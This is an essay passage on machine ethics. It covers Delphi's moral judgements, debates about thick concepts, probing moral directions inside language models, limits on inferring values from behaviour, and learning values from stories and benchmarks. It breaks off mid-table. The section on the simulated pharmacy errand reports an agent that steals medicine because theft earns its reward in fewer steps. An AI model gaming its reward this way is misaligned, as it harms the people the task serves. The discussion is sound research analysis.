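Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave Delphi examples to learn from instead of moral principles. They explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that principles often conflict in ordinary life. If you lie to protect the feelings of someone you love, you break one rule to keep another, and no accepted formula settles which rule should take priority. They also wanted to keep their own moral opinions out of the system as far as possible.

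Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines four existing datasets. About 1.5 million of its 1.7 million items came from Social Chemistry, a set of short rules of thumb about everyday situations. The rest came from short stories containing a moral and an immoral act, posts that people had checked for prejudice, and simple scenarios with a clear answer. Paid online workers supplied the judgements, and most of those whose background is known were white, educated Americans. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that many of the situations came from Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly.

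People made fewer than 1.7 million judgements themselves, because the researchers used software to produce variants. The software changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", for example, and Delphi learned to agree with the first and disagree with the second. The software also turned statements into questions or added details about the situation.

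Delphi had two main tasks. It had to agree or disagree with statements such as "women cannot be scientists", and it had to classify acts as good, bad or a matter of personal choice, adding a few words such as "It's irresponsible". The researchers started from a version of a Google language model, with 11 billion adjustable numbers, that had extra training on common-sense questions. They chose this version because judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen.

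To measure accuracy, the researchers took 1,000 items that were not in Delphi's training data and asked three online workers whether Delphi's answer to each was plausible. The workers accepted 92.8% of the answers by majority vote. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with worked examples in its prompt. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. These figures measure agreement with a particular group of people, and Delphi was trained on other items from the same collection. Its lead over GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that it understood morality better in general.

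### What Delphi got right and wrong

Delphi could often tell which details of a situation mattered. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It called mowing the lawn late at night rude, unless you lived in the middle of nowhere.

Delphi's mistakes could be bizarre. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay, and genocide as wrong but okay "if it creates jobs". Members of the public found more examples. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Delphi's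 website had a disclaimer within days, and visitors later had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

The cat example suggests that Delphi had a weak grasp of why acts are wrong. Anyone who knows why torturing a cat is cruel also knows that it makes no difference whether someone is watching. The two descriptions of the act mean nearly the same thing, so Delphi must have been reacting to the wording. The researchers suspected something similar in the genocide case, where a phrase that usually goes with good deeds had improved the verdict.

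Delphi's developers tried to correct such errors with a second program. It broke an act into parts, collected Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and added ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looked for the overall verdict that left the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone classified "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but the combined system classified it as bad. The combined system was 3.7% more accurate on difficult questions from the public and 2% less accurate on ordinary items.

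In another test, closer to the topic of a good society, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong response to 1.3% of these sentences, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people or people from places such as North Korea. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. They concluded that Delphi had learned to treat claims about the world as it is differently from claims about an ideal one. Some of the 1.3% may not have been mistakes, because "people in this country have the right to own property" can be a claim about the country's laws, and in some countries it would be false.

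Later language models can discuss moral questions without a Norm Bank. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which people rated models' moral advice as good as or better than that of professional ethicists. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, and post-training may have taught the models some of what Delphi learned from the Norm Bank. Still, current models can readily explain why new jobs would not excuse a genocide.

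Delphi may have learned much of its morality before it was trained on the Norm Bank. With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, it reached 86.9% accuracy on an automatic version of the test, compared with 93.2% with the full set. The examples probably taught it more about how to express a verdict than about what people condemn.

### Thick concepts

Many of Delphi's verdicts were more specific than "good" or "bad". It called driving a friend to the airport without your licence "irresponsible" and cleaning a toilet with a wedding dress "disgusting". Philosophers call concepts like these thick, because they describe and evaluate at once. "Cruel", "brave" and "exploitative" are also thick. "Good", "wrong" and "ought" are thin, because they evaluate with little description.

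The American philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that thick concepts undermine any sharp division between facts and values. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he pointed out that a historian can write that a regime's cruelty provoked rebellions. The historian is giving a factual explanation of the rebellions, but also criticising the regime. Putnam accepted that we can distinguish facts from values for some purposes, but he denied that every statement is either factual or evaluative. He said that the two are entangled in words like "cruel".

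Defenders of the division reply that "cruel" means something like "causes great suffering" plus an expression of disapproval, and that only the first part states a fact. Putnam answered that surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel. Conversely, someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from developing their talent is cruel even if the victim never suffers noticeably. We could add to the definition that the harm must be needless or malicious, but then we would have to judge what counts as needless, and that seems to bring the evaluation back.

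If Putnam is right, the worry that a machine could learn all the facts and still miss the values is partly misconceived. Newspapers and histories describe and evaluate society C at the same time when they report that its police humiliate prisoners and its ministers are corrupt. A machine that learns to use "humiliate" and "corrupt" correctly learns something about what people value. It could still lack judgement of its own, though, and no "ought" would follow from purely neutral statements.

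### Is there a pattern in what we call cruel?

The British philosopher John McDowell gave a further reason to think that the two parts of a thick concept cannot be separated. Suppose a boy pulls the wings off a fly, a mother refuses to speak to her son for a week, and an official sends an old man to the back of the queue over a missing stamp. We might call all three acts cruel, though as physical events they have almost nothing in common. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell argued that an outsider may be unable to recognise any pattern in such acts without understanding our evaluation of them. The outsider could memorise every act we had ever called cruel and still not know whether to call a new one cruel.

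McDowell did not require the outsider to share our disapproval. A historian can learn what courtiers meant by "honour" without caring about honour, as long as she can imagine caring about it. He also accepted that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they differ in some other way as well. But he doubted that these differences always form a pattern we could describe in neutral terms. If he is right, a machine that did not understand why people object to cruelty could not make up for this with more examples.

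Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued the opposite in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They wrote mainly about "right", but their argument also works for "cruel". A child hears people call a limited number of acts cruel, then applies the word to new acts in ways others mostly accept. If the acts had nothing in common that one could describe neutrally, she couldn't have learned from the examples how to do this. So there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

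A defender of McDowell can compare "cruel" with "funny". A child learns what "funny" means from a few jokes because she already laughs at roughly the same things as everyone else. She can recognise other jokes by whether they make her laugh, without finding a neutral feature that they all share. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that making people laugh is itself a feature one can describe neutrally. That seems right, but a learner without a sense of humour would need another way to find out what makes people laugh.

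### What Delphi adds to the dispute

Delphi seems to be the kind of outsider that McDowell thought would fail. It presumably disapproves of nothing, yet it learned from a limited set of examples and then gave acceptable verdicts on more than nine in ten new ones. The researchers also wrote 259 situations that added details to simple acts. Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, though they matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time. These results look like good evidence for Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

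But some of Delphi's inputs already contained much of the evaluation, in phrases such as "a car you stole", "because you feel lazy" and "spread fake news". Even the more neutral phrases were selective. Whoever wrote "killing a bear to save a child" mentioned the child and left out the weather and the bear's weight because they knew what would matter to a reader. On McDowell's view, picking out what matters is the part that requires an understanding of our values, and people had already done it for Delphi. The Google model Delphi was built on had also learned from a vast amount of text in which people praise and blame each other.

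Delphi's performance therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a system which probably has no feelings can learn how people apply value words to new cases, provided that people describe the cases. McDowell could accept this and say that Delphi found a pattern that our shared concerns had put into our language. His opponents could reply that the pattern is still neutral, because a text is a sequence of letters, which anyone can describe without evaluating anything. I think this reply is correct, but it only shows that there is a neutral pattern in how people write about cruel acts, and the dispute was about the acts themselves.

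A better test would give a model neutral records of what people did, such as films of their movements, and a list of which acts were cruel. The model must also have learned nothing from human language, or it could rely on our evaluations again. Success would be more informative than failure, because such a model might fail simply from understanding too little about people.

Delphi's failures are also ambiguous. When a model condones torture that nobody sees, it seems to have memorised examples of wrong acts without understanding why people object to them, as McDowell would expect. But larger models no longer make such obvious mistakes, so Delphi may have been too small or too poorly trained to learn the whole pattern.

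### Looking inside newer models

Researchers have begun to look for moral concepts inside language models as well as in their answers. When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If sentences about unfairness tend to lie further along a particular line in this space than other sentences do, researchers say the model has a direction for fairness.

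Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for such directions in three small base models. The study used six categories from moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each category had 40 pairs of similar sentences, one on a moral matter and one neutral. A simple program called a linear probe learned from 32 of the pairs to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. It did this by giving a weight to each number in the model's list, and these weights define the direction.

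Reblitz-Richardson then compared the six directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity would be close to 1 if the models only detected that a sentence had something to do with morality, and close to 0 if they represented care and fairness as unrelated topics. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So the models distinguish the moral categories but also represent something they share.

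The shared part may reflect emotion rather than anything specifically moral, because sentences about betrayal and harm are more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study did not rule this out. Each probe also had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so the exact directions could be unreliable. Reblitz-Richardson tried to check this by repeating the training on resampled pairs. Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and the other three foundations form another. The models showed no sign of this grouping, but the test could not have given a statistically significant result either way, because six categories can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways.

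Yu and colleagues studied 14 larger models with 7 to 70 billion adjustable numbers, including some that had been post-trained and some that had not. They used short stories about violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found the direction for care by subtracting a model's average internal state for other stories from its average for stories about care. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and found that the models separated the posts in line with the labels. Models already had these directions before post-training, which altered some of them.

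Yu and colleagues also changed the models' internal states directly. When they added one of the directions while a model was working on an answer, its moral judgements shifted predictably. A probe can find information that a model never uses, but this experiment shows that these directions can influence what a model writes. It does not show that the model uses them in the same way when nobody interferes. The researchers also note that a single direction can mix several meanings, and they cite earlier findings that models sometimes state a principle and then judge a concrete case differently.

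Jackson, Pettit and Smith would probably welcome these results, because a direction is a pattern that one can write down as a list of weights, even though nobody could have stated it in words. But the pattern is this simple in a space that the models learned from human texts, so McDowell's defenders can respond as they did to Delphi. The results are clearer evidence against the suspicion that models only repeat familiar phrases, since the directions also fit posts that the researchers had not used to find them.

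A direction for fairness is different from a view about what is fair, because it may indicate only that fairness is at issue, as it would be in both a defence and a criticism of C's government. Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The probes distinguished these dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy, but Reblitz-Richardson interprets what the probes detected as a representation of the conflict, not a decision about whether the nurse was right.

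### From what people think to what is right

Talat and colleagues object to predicting moral judgements at all. Delphi learned what some people think, but it output verdicts such as "It's wrong", which are claims about how one ought to act. They argue that a system that produces such verdicts inevitably prescribes morality as well as describing it, because it treats the average opinion as correct and reinforces that opinion by repeating it.

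Talat and colleagues compare Delphi's use of many people's judgements with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was almost exactly right. Someone could weigh the ox to check the guesses, but they think moral questions have no answer that anyone can check in this way. They also mention that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, where a model trained on local opinion could learn to approve of discrimination. Moral views change because people argue with the majority, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible, which they describe as "populism without democracy".

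Some of their criticisms concern the data. When asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", which is sensible health advice but not really a moral judgement. The examples are also very short, and people may judge an act differently when they know more about the situation. Better data could reduce these problems, but the main objection would remain even if Delphi predicted people's opinions perfectly.

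In a revised version of the 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi resembles an opinion survey. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and reporting those views does not mean endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should follow the majority would require a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they do not make. They warn against using Delphi as a moral authority and leave open whether moral truths exist. If such truths exist, averaging many judgements might bring us closer to them, as averaging people's guesses does for the number of marbles in a jar.

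The comparison with marbles only works if people's mistakes tend to cancel out. When most people share a prejudice, asking more of them makes the average more precise without making it more accurate, and everyone living in a period can share the same error. This is a problem even if moral questions have correct answers, which Talat and colleagues deny.

Delphi resembles a survey in what it learned, but less so in how it presented the results. A survey reports what share of people in a particular country disapprove of something, while Delphi's output gave neither the share nor the country. The researchers could have had it answer "Most of the Americans we asked would call this rude", which anyone could have checked.

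In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose between possible sentences for a story, to make the story more morally positive. The online workers' opinions therefore determined what got written. Such opinions could also determine who gets help if a government in B used a model like Delphi to choose between benefit rules.

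## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people value

Delphi learned from verdicts that people had put into words, but a machine could also try to learn values from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a score for each thing a system might do, and the system learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers from a person's actions what reward that person seems to be pursuing.

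In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour does not determine what a person wants, even for an observer who sees all of it and prefers simple explanations. So a machine that is told nothing about what is good cannot find out which society suits people best just by watching them vote, work and emigrate.

### Reward, planner and policy

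Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in three parts. A reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. A policy *π* lists what the person does in each situation. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of choosing would do exactly what this person does.

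Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) assume that the machine already knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation cannot help. The machine only has to split the policy into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. Any reward function will fit the policy if the machine can choose the planner freely.

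Researchers already knew that rewards were ambiguous in milder ways. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which actions are best, so that ambiguity is harmless. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view or dislike the motorway toll, but an observer can find out which by watching her on a day when there is no toll. This works only if she reliably picks the route that suits her, and Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without that assumption.

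### Three explanations of a vote for B

Suppose citizens can choose between society A, where everyone has an income of 40, and society B, where three groups have incomes of 90, 60 and 30. They don't know which group they will end up in, and they always vote for B. At least three explanations predict this.

| Type of voter | Reward for A | Reward for B | How the planner chooses | Vote | Better for the voter |
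|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | −1 | 1 | Picks the higher reward | B | B |
| Contrary | 1 | −1 | Picks the lower reward | B | A |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks B whatever the rewards | B | Neither |

Offering the contrary voters a way out of B would not expose them, because they would refuse it precisely because they want it. In every other situation too, they do whatever the sensible voters do. This follows if −*p* is the planner that treats any reward function *R* as *p* would treat −*R*. When −*p* receives −*R*, the two minus signs cancel, giving the original policy, *p*(*R*).

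Contrary voters are implausible, but more realistic explanations have the same consequence. The citizens may care most about not ending up on 30, while each feels sure that this will happen to somebody else. They would then vote for B even though A would suit them better. Opponents of B might well argue this during a campaign, and its supporters would answer that voters know what they want.

A government that guesses wrong could do a lot of harm. If it introduces B and the voters are contrary, they get −1 when they could have had 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, they lose 1 on average, whether they are sensible or contrary. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that a machine with no information about the reward cannot guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

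### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

Suppose the shortest program for the citizens' policy has a million characters. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than that. The indifferent pair is only slightly longer, because it adds just a reward of zero and an instruction to follow the policy regardless of reward. Another short pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. If this pair were correct, people would never make mistakes, and a woman who locked herself out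 of her house would have wanted to be locked out. A third pair reverses the sign of that reward and has a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three pairs degenerate.

They also argue, without claiming a proof, that any explanation we would find reasonable is considerably more complex, because it would have to specify every bias and its exact strength. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

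This part of the argument is open to doubt. A reasonable explanation would be long, but so is the policy. If people's wants and biases cause them to act as they do, a program that describes those causes might be the shortest way to produce the policy. Physicists could similarly replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

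Even if that objection succeeds, it does not rule out the contrary voters. Whatever the reasonable pair is, reversing it adds only a couple of minus signs. Which pair needs the extra signs depends on the programming language, so the razor does not reliably favour the reasonable one. In a language whose basic instruction is "find the lowest", the sensible voters would need them. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting a program's running time as well as its length did not solve the problem either.

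### Normative assumptions

The machine needs a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as "people usually vote for what they want". It cannot deduce this belief from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and conclude that people must share them because people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree.

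Looking inside a person's head would not be enough on its own to show what they value. In another of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds a particular pair of tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, we could distinguish these motives by checking whether it matches the bet when its estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it. But we would have to know which of its variables represented that chance, and nothing in a brain is labelled to show what it represents.

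### Recent work on identifying rewards

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied whether an observer can tell a biased person from an unbiased one. They imagine someone who plays several slot machines and learns from wins and losses which one pays best. Suppose a machine pays out half the time, and the player notices every win but mistakes one loss in five for a win. The machine will seem to her to pay out 60% of the time, because 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If she misperceives all the machines this way, she will play exactly like an unbiased person whose machines really have the higher odds. An observer who sees only which machines the two players choose can only guess which of them is biased.

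An experiment can reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. If an observer makes a player's favourite machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased player will abandon it, while a biased player will keep playing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough losing streak separates the two as reliably as the observer likes, if the player was confident enough in the machine beforehand. They leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering. To run this test on the citizens, a government would have to make B fail repeatedly and see whether they ever turned against it. The proof also assumes that the observer knows how players learn and that players are trying to win, so it rules out contrary players.

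Other researchers add assumptions or aim for less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that watching one fixed pair of strategies can make it impossible to recover the exact reward, so it looks for one that would produce roughly the same strategic behaviour. Its method assumes that the players are close to optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that observations from sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that carries over to new ones, even if the exact reward remains unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from what an agent wants to what it believes about the world. This also matters for voters, who may misjudge their own prospects.

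These methods can be useful in practice. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, systems that model people's irrationality can infer rewards better than systems that assume people are perfectly rational. But a model of irrationality is a normative assumption, so its success does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

### Prior's tea drinkers and Russell's repair

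Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought". To judge the comparison, we need a precise version of Hume's claim. The simplest version, that factual premises never entail a moral conclusion, is false. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an argument that Pigden (2025) presents as a dilemma in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*.

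Prior starts with the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either–or" sentence is true if one half of it is. If the either–or sentence is moral, Prior has derived a moral conclusion from a fact. If it isn't, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral claim. The second argument has a false premise, but it is still logically valid.

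In *How to prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell (2022) proved a version of the law that avoids this problem. She supposes that some possible worlds, or ways the world could be, are "superb", and that something ought to be so if it is so in every superb world. She calls a sentence normative if changing which worlds are superb, while keeping every ordinary fact the same, could turn it from true to false. She proved that premises that are not normative never entail a normative conclusion, unless they guarantee that conclusion whichever worlds are superb.

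Suppose the argument's premises are true, and some change in which worlds are superb would make its conclusion false. The premises would still be true after the change because they are not normative. So the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, which means the argument is invalid.

The "either–or" sentence in Prior's first argument is normative by Russell's definition, but the exception applies because, once tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true whichever worlds are superb. In his second argument, the premises taken together are already normative. If tea-drinking is rare, the "either–or" sentence is true only if all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which depends on which worlds are superb. The exception also covers arguments such as "nobody can do this, so it is not the case that anybody ought to". It allows only conclusions that would hold under any norms, so facts alone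 never settle a choice between rival norms.

### How the two results compare

The claim that the citizens ought to get B does not follow from their votes. We can show this with Russell's method, by keeping every vote the same and changing which worlds are superb. Armstrong and Mindermann also keep every vote the same, but change the planner and reward function together. In both proofs, the answer changes while the evidence stays the same, because the answer depends on something the evidence does not determine.

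But the two proofs are about different conclusions. Whether the citizens want B is a psychological question. Even if a machine could show that they do, B might not be good, because people can want an unjust society. The two problems are closest when we have to decide what counts as a mistake. To say whether overconfident voters really want B, we have to decide whether their confidence is an error to correct for, and this seems to involve a view about how people ought to choose.

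The results also limit an observer in different ways. Russell's theorem is about strict logical entailment, and she proves similar barriers between the past and the future and between particular cases and universal claims. Scientists routinely get past those barriers by accepting well-supported conclusions that their data do not strictly entail, often by favouring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is stronger in this respect, because it shows that favouring simplicity does not help an observer choose between the sensible voters and the contrary ones.

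Pigden argues that Russell's theorem does not support the view that value judgements are not factual. Another of Russell's barriers separates the past from the future, and nobody thinks it makes claims about the future any less factual.

### Reading other people charitably

People manage to work out what others want, so they must rely on more than behaviour and simplicity. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis tried to say what else they use. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asked what determines what Karl believes, wants and means.

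Lewis answered with a set of common-sense principles about people. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, we should attribute to him beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Another is the principle of charity, that we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. Lewis admitted that this means what *we* think he ought to, since the alternative is to go by an opinion we don't hold. Under this principle, Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel, but we assume that his basic values are roughly the same as ours.

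The principle about good reasons rules out the contrary and indifferent voters. Lewis thought that such principles help to define what a desire is, rather than being just more assumptions. If he is right, a "reward" that someone always avoids is not something she wants. This is a good reply to the most extreme part of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Lewis also anticipated that sort of proof, writing that if somebody proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

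Overconfident voters are harder to interpret, because voting for B makes sense both for someone who wants the higher average income and for someone who dreads poverty but is sure of escaping it. Under the principle of charity, we consider what we would have wanted and believed in the citizens' place. An interpreter who judges societies by average income will therefore probably conclude that the citizens got what they wanted, while one who judges them by the poorest group will suspect that the citizens misjudged the risk. Adrian Piper raises a similar worry about Lewis in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, where she asks whether we can ever understand other people on their own terms or must always fit their behaviour to our own preconceptions.

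Charity therefore brings in a value premise from the interpreter. This matters more because interpreters disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Lewis accepted that some cases, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief, have no single right interpretation.

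### What people say they regret

A language model also has evidence that a silent observer lacks, because people write things like "I should never have voted for B." But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, writing is just another action, and a contrary voter would write that sentence when she was delighted with her vote. So the model has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Lewis included a principle of truthfulness for this purpose. We make a similar assumption whenever we learn anything from another person, including train times, so it does not bring in a value premise.

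The model does need a value premise to decide which statements should count. Suppose three citizens wrote before the vote that B was worth the risk, and each then ends up in a different group. The woman who earns 30 writes that her vote was the worst mistake of her life, while the man who earns 90 calls his the best decision he ever made. Her vote may have been a mistake, or a reasonable gamble that went badly, since two of the three groups in B earn more than anyone in A. To choose between these readings, we have to decide whether regret afterwards counts for more than judgement beforehand. Asking the citizens again may not settle the matter, because even the order of the questions can affect what people say about their own values.

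Text helps more with the assumptions themselves. People often write about one another's mistakes, so a model can learn which explanations they find reasonable. It can then describe the normative assumptions people share. It might report, for example, that most people would call the woman on 30 unlucky rather than foolish. Using those assumptions to decide which society the citizens should get is a further step. Armstrong draws a related distinction in *preferences as an instinctive stance* between attributing preferences to people in order to predict what they will do and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

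## Learning values from stories and films

A machine that only watches people vote cannot tell a sensible voter from a contrary one, because a vote does not show the voter's motives. Stories often do. A novelist can write that a woman voted for B because she dreaded poverty and felt sure of escaping it, and then describe what her vote did to her neighbours. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) that stories contain values a culture holds but does not spell out, and that machines could learn these values from them.

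### An errand to the pharmacy

In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tried this in a simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. A software agent had to bring medicine home, preferably a strong one that requires a prescription. A person would see a doctor, withdraw money and pay. An agent that earns a reward only for coming home with the medicine will steal it, because stealing takes fewer steps.

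Their method starts with many people's accounts of the same errand. Software groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing into events, such as "withdraw money", and discards the rest. It then builds a plot graph, which contains the events, a list of which events must come before others, and a list of pairs that never occur in the same story. For example, a customer has to reach the pharmacy before buying anything there, and a doctor cannot both write a prescription and refuse to. The software then works out every story the graph allows, 213 in the pharmacy case, and arranges them in a tree that branches wherever two stories diverge.

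For each new event it reaches in the tree, the agent earns 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event, so an event that occurs in half the stories is worth 5. It loses a point for any other step. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree, because otherwise it could collect points forever by walking in and out of the bank. After 200,000 practice runs, it got a prescription at the clinic, withdrew money, bought the strong medicine and went home. One examination in four failed at random. When that happened, the agent tried the doctor's office, and if that failed too, it bought a weak medicine that needs no prescription.

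Earlier research had built plot graphs from stories by online workers. Harrison and Riedl instead drew up this one by hand, so these stories were not crowdsourced. They also matched the graph's events to the agent's actions by hand.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl showed 83 people recordings of the story-trained agent, Quixote, next to recordings of other agents. In 108 comparisons with an agent that earned points only for bringing medicine home, viewers found Quixote more humanlike 74 times and less humanlike 20 times. Quixote did worse against an agent modelled on human players. The researchers thought this was because Quixote went to the bank between two attempts to get a prescription, while people prefer to finish one errand before starting another.

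They also deleted single events from the tree. Most deletions did no harm, but when they removed "withdraw money" or either of the two "buy" events, the agent went back to stealing. Buying the medicine meant asking for it first, which lost the agent an extra point, and the purchase no longer earned it anything. So Quixote had learned which steps earned points, and the honest steps happened to be among them, but it had never learned that theft is wrong. A child who heard the same stories with the payment left out would probably still assume that customers pay.

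Such gaps are normal, because storytellers leave out what their listeners already know. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) makes the related objection that stories may not contain enough detail to teach something as complicated as driving. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system from Riedl's group, in which the agent compares its own surroundings with the world of an example story and rewards itself for making the two more alike.

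### Goofus and Gallant

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used the American children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* to teach programs to tell good behaviour from bad. Unlike most stories, the strip is explicit about which character behaves well. Gallant always does the proper thing and Goofus always does the improper one. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained several programs on half of the sentences. The best program, based on a Google language model called BERT, classified 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 81.8% for a group of twenty people.

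The comparison gives the program an advantage because it had learned from hundreds of the comic's own labels. The researchers also told their human participants to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, but surprising behaviour is not always bad. We might be surprised if a boy handed in a wallet full of cash, for example, but not if he lied about his homework.

Frazier and colleagues then tested the programs on two other collections labelled by online workers. One came from *Plotto*, a 1920s manual of plots for writers, and the other from fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek*. Without extra training, the best programs correctly labelled 74.1% of the *Plotto* events and 73.1% of the science-fiction events. The paper's other figures imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done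 just as well, although the best program did find about half of the events with the less common label. In the science-fiction collection, the more common label covered only about 63% of events, so the programs had learned something from the comic that also applied to these stories. Extra training on each collection raised the scores to 83.8% and 87.4%.

The researchers note that the comic reflects American norms, and that anyone could swap the labels and train a program to prefer Goofus. Language models surpassed programs like these long ago, but whoever trains a machine on stories still has to decide which characters it should copy.

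### SciFi-Benchmark

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) compared a modern language model's moral choices with those of the robots and computers in science fiction. It drew on 824 works, mostly films, television series and novels, along with 95 scientific books about AI and robots.

The researchers asked the model to list works in which a machine makes an ethical decision and to recall each such moment from memory, without consulting the films or books. It then described the situation, stated what the machine did, and invented better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. One question is about HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has just killed one astronaut. The model has to decide whether HAL should let another back into the ship or leave him outside.

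People voted on only a small part of this material, 51 questions with 264 answers. These came from *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, the play *R.U.R.*, Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's non-fiction book *Superintelligence*. Three raters marked each answer as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made the test easier.

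They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with and without a "constitution", which here means a set of rules in the model's instructions.

| What the researchers compared with the raters' votes | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Decisions that the fictional machines made | 21.2% |
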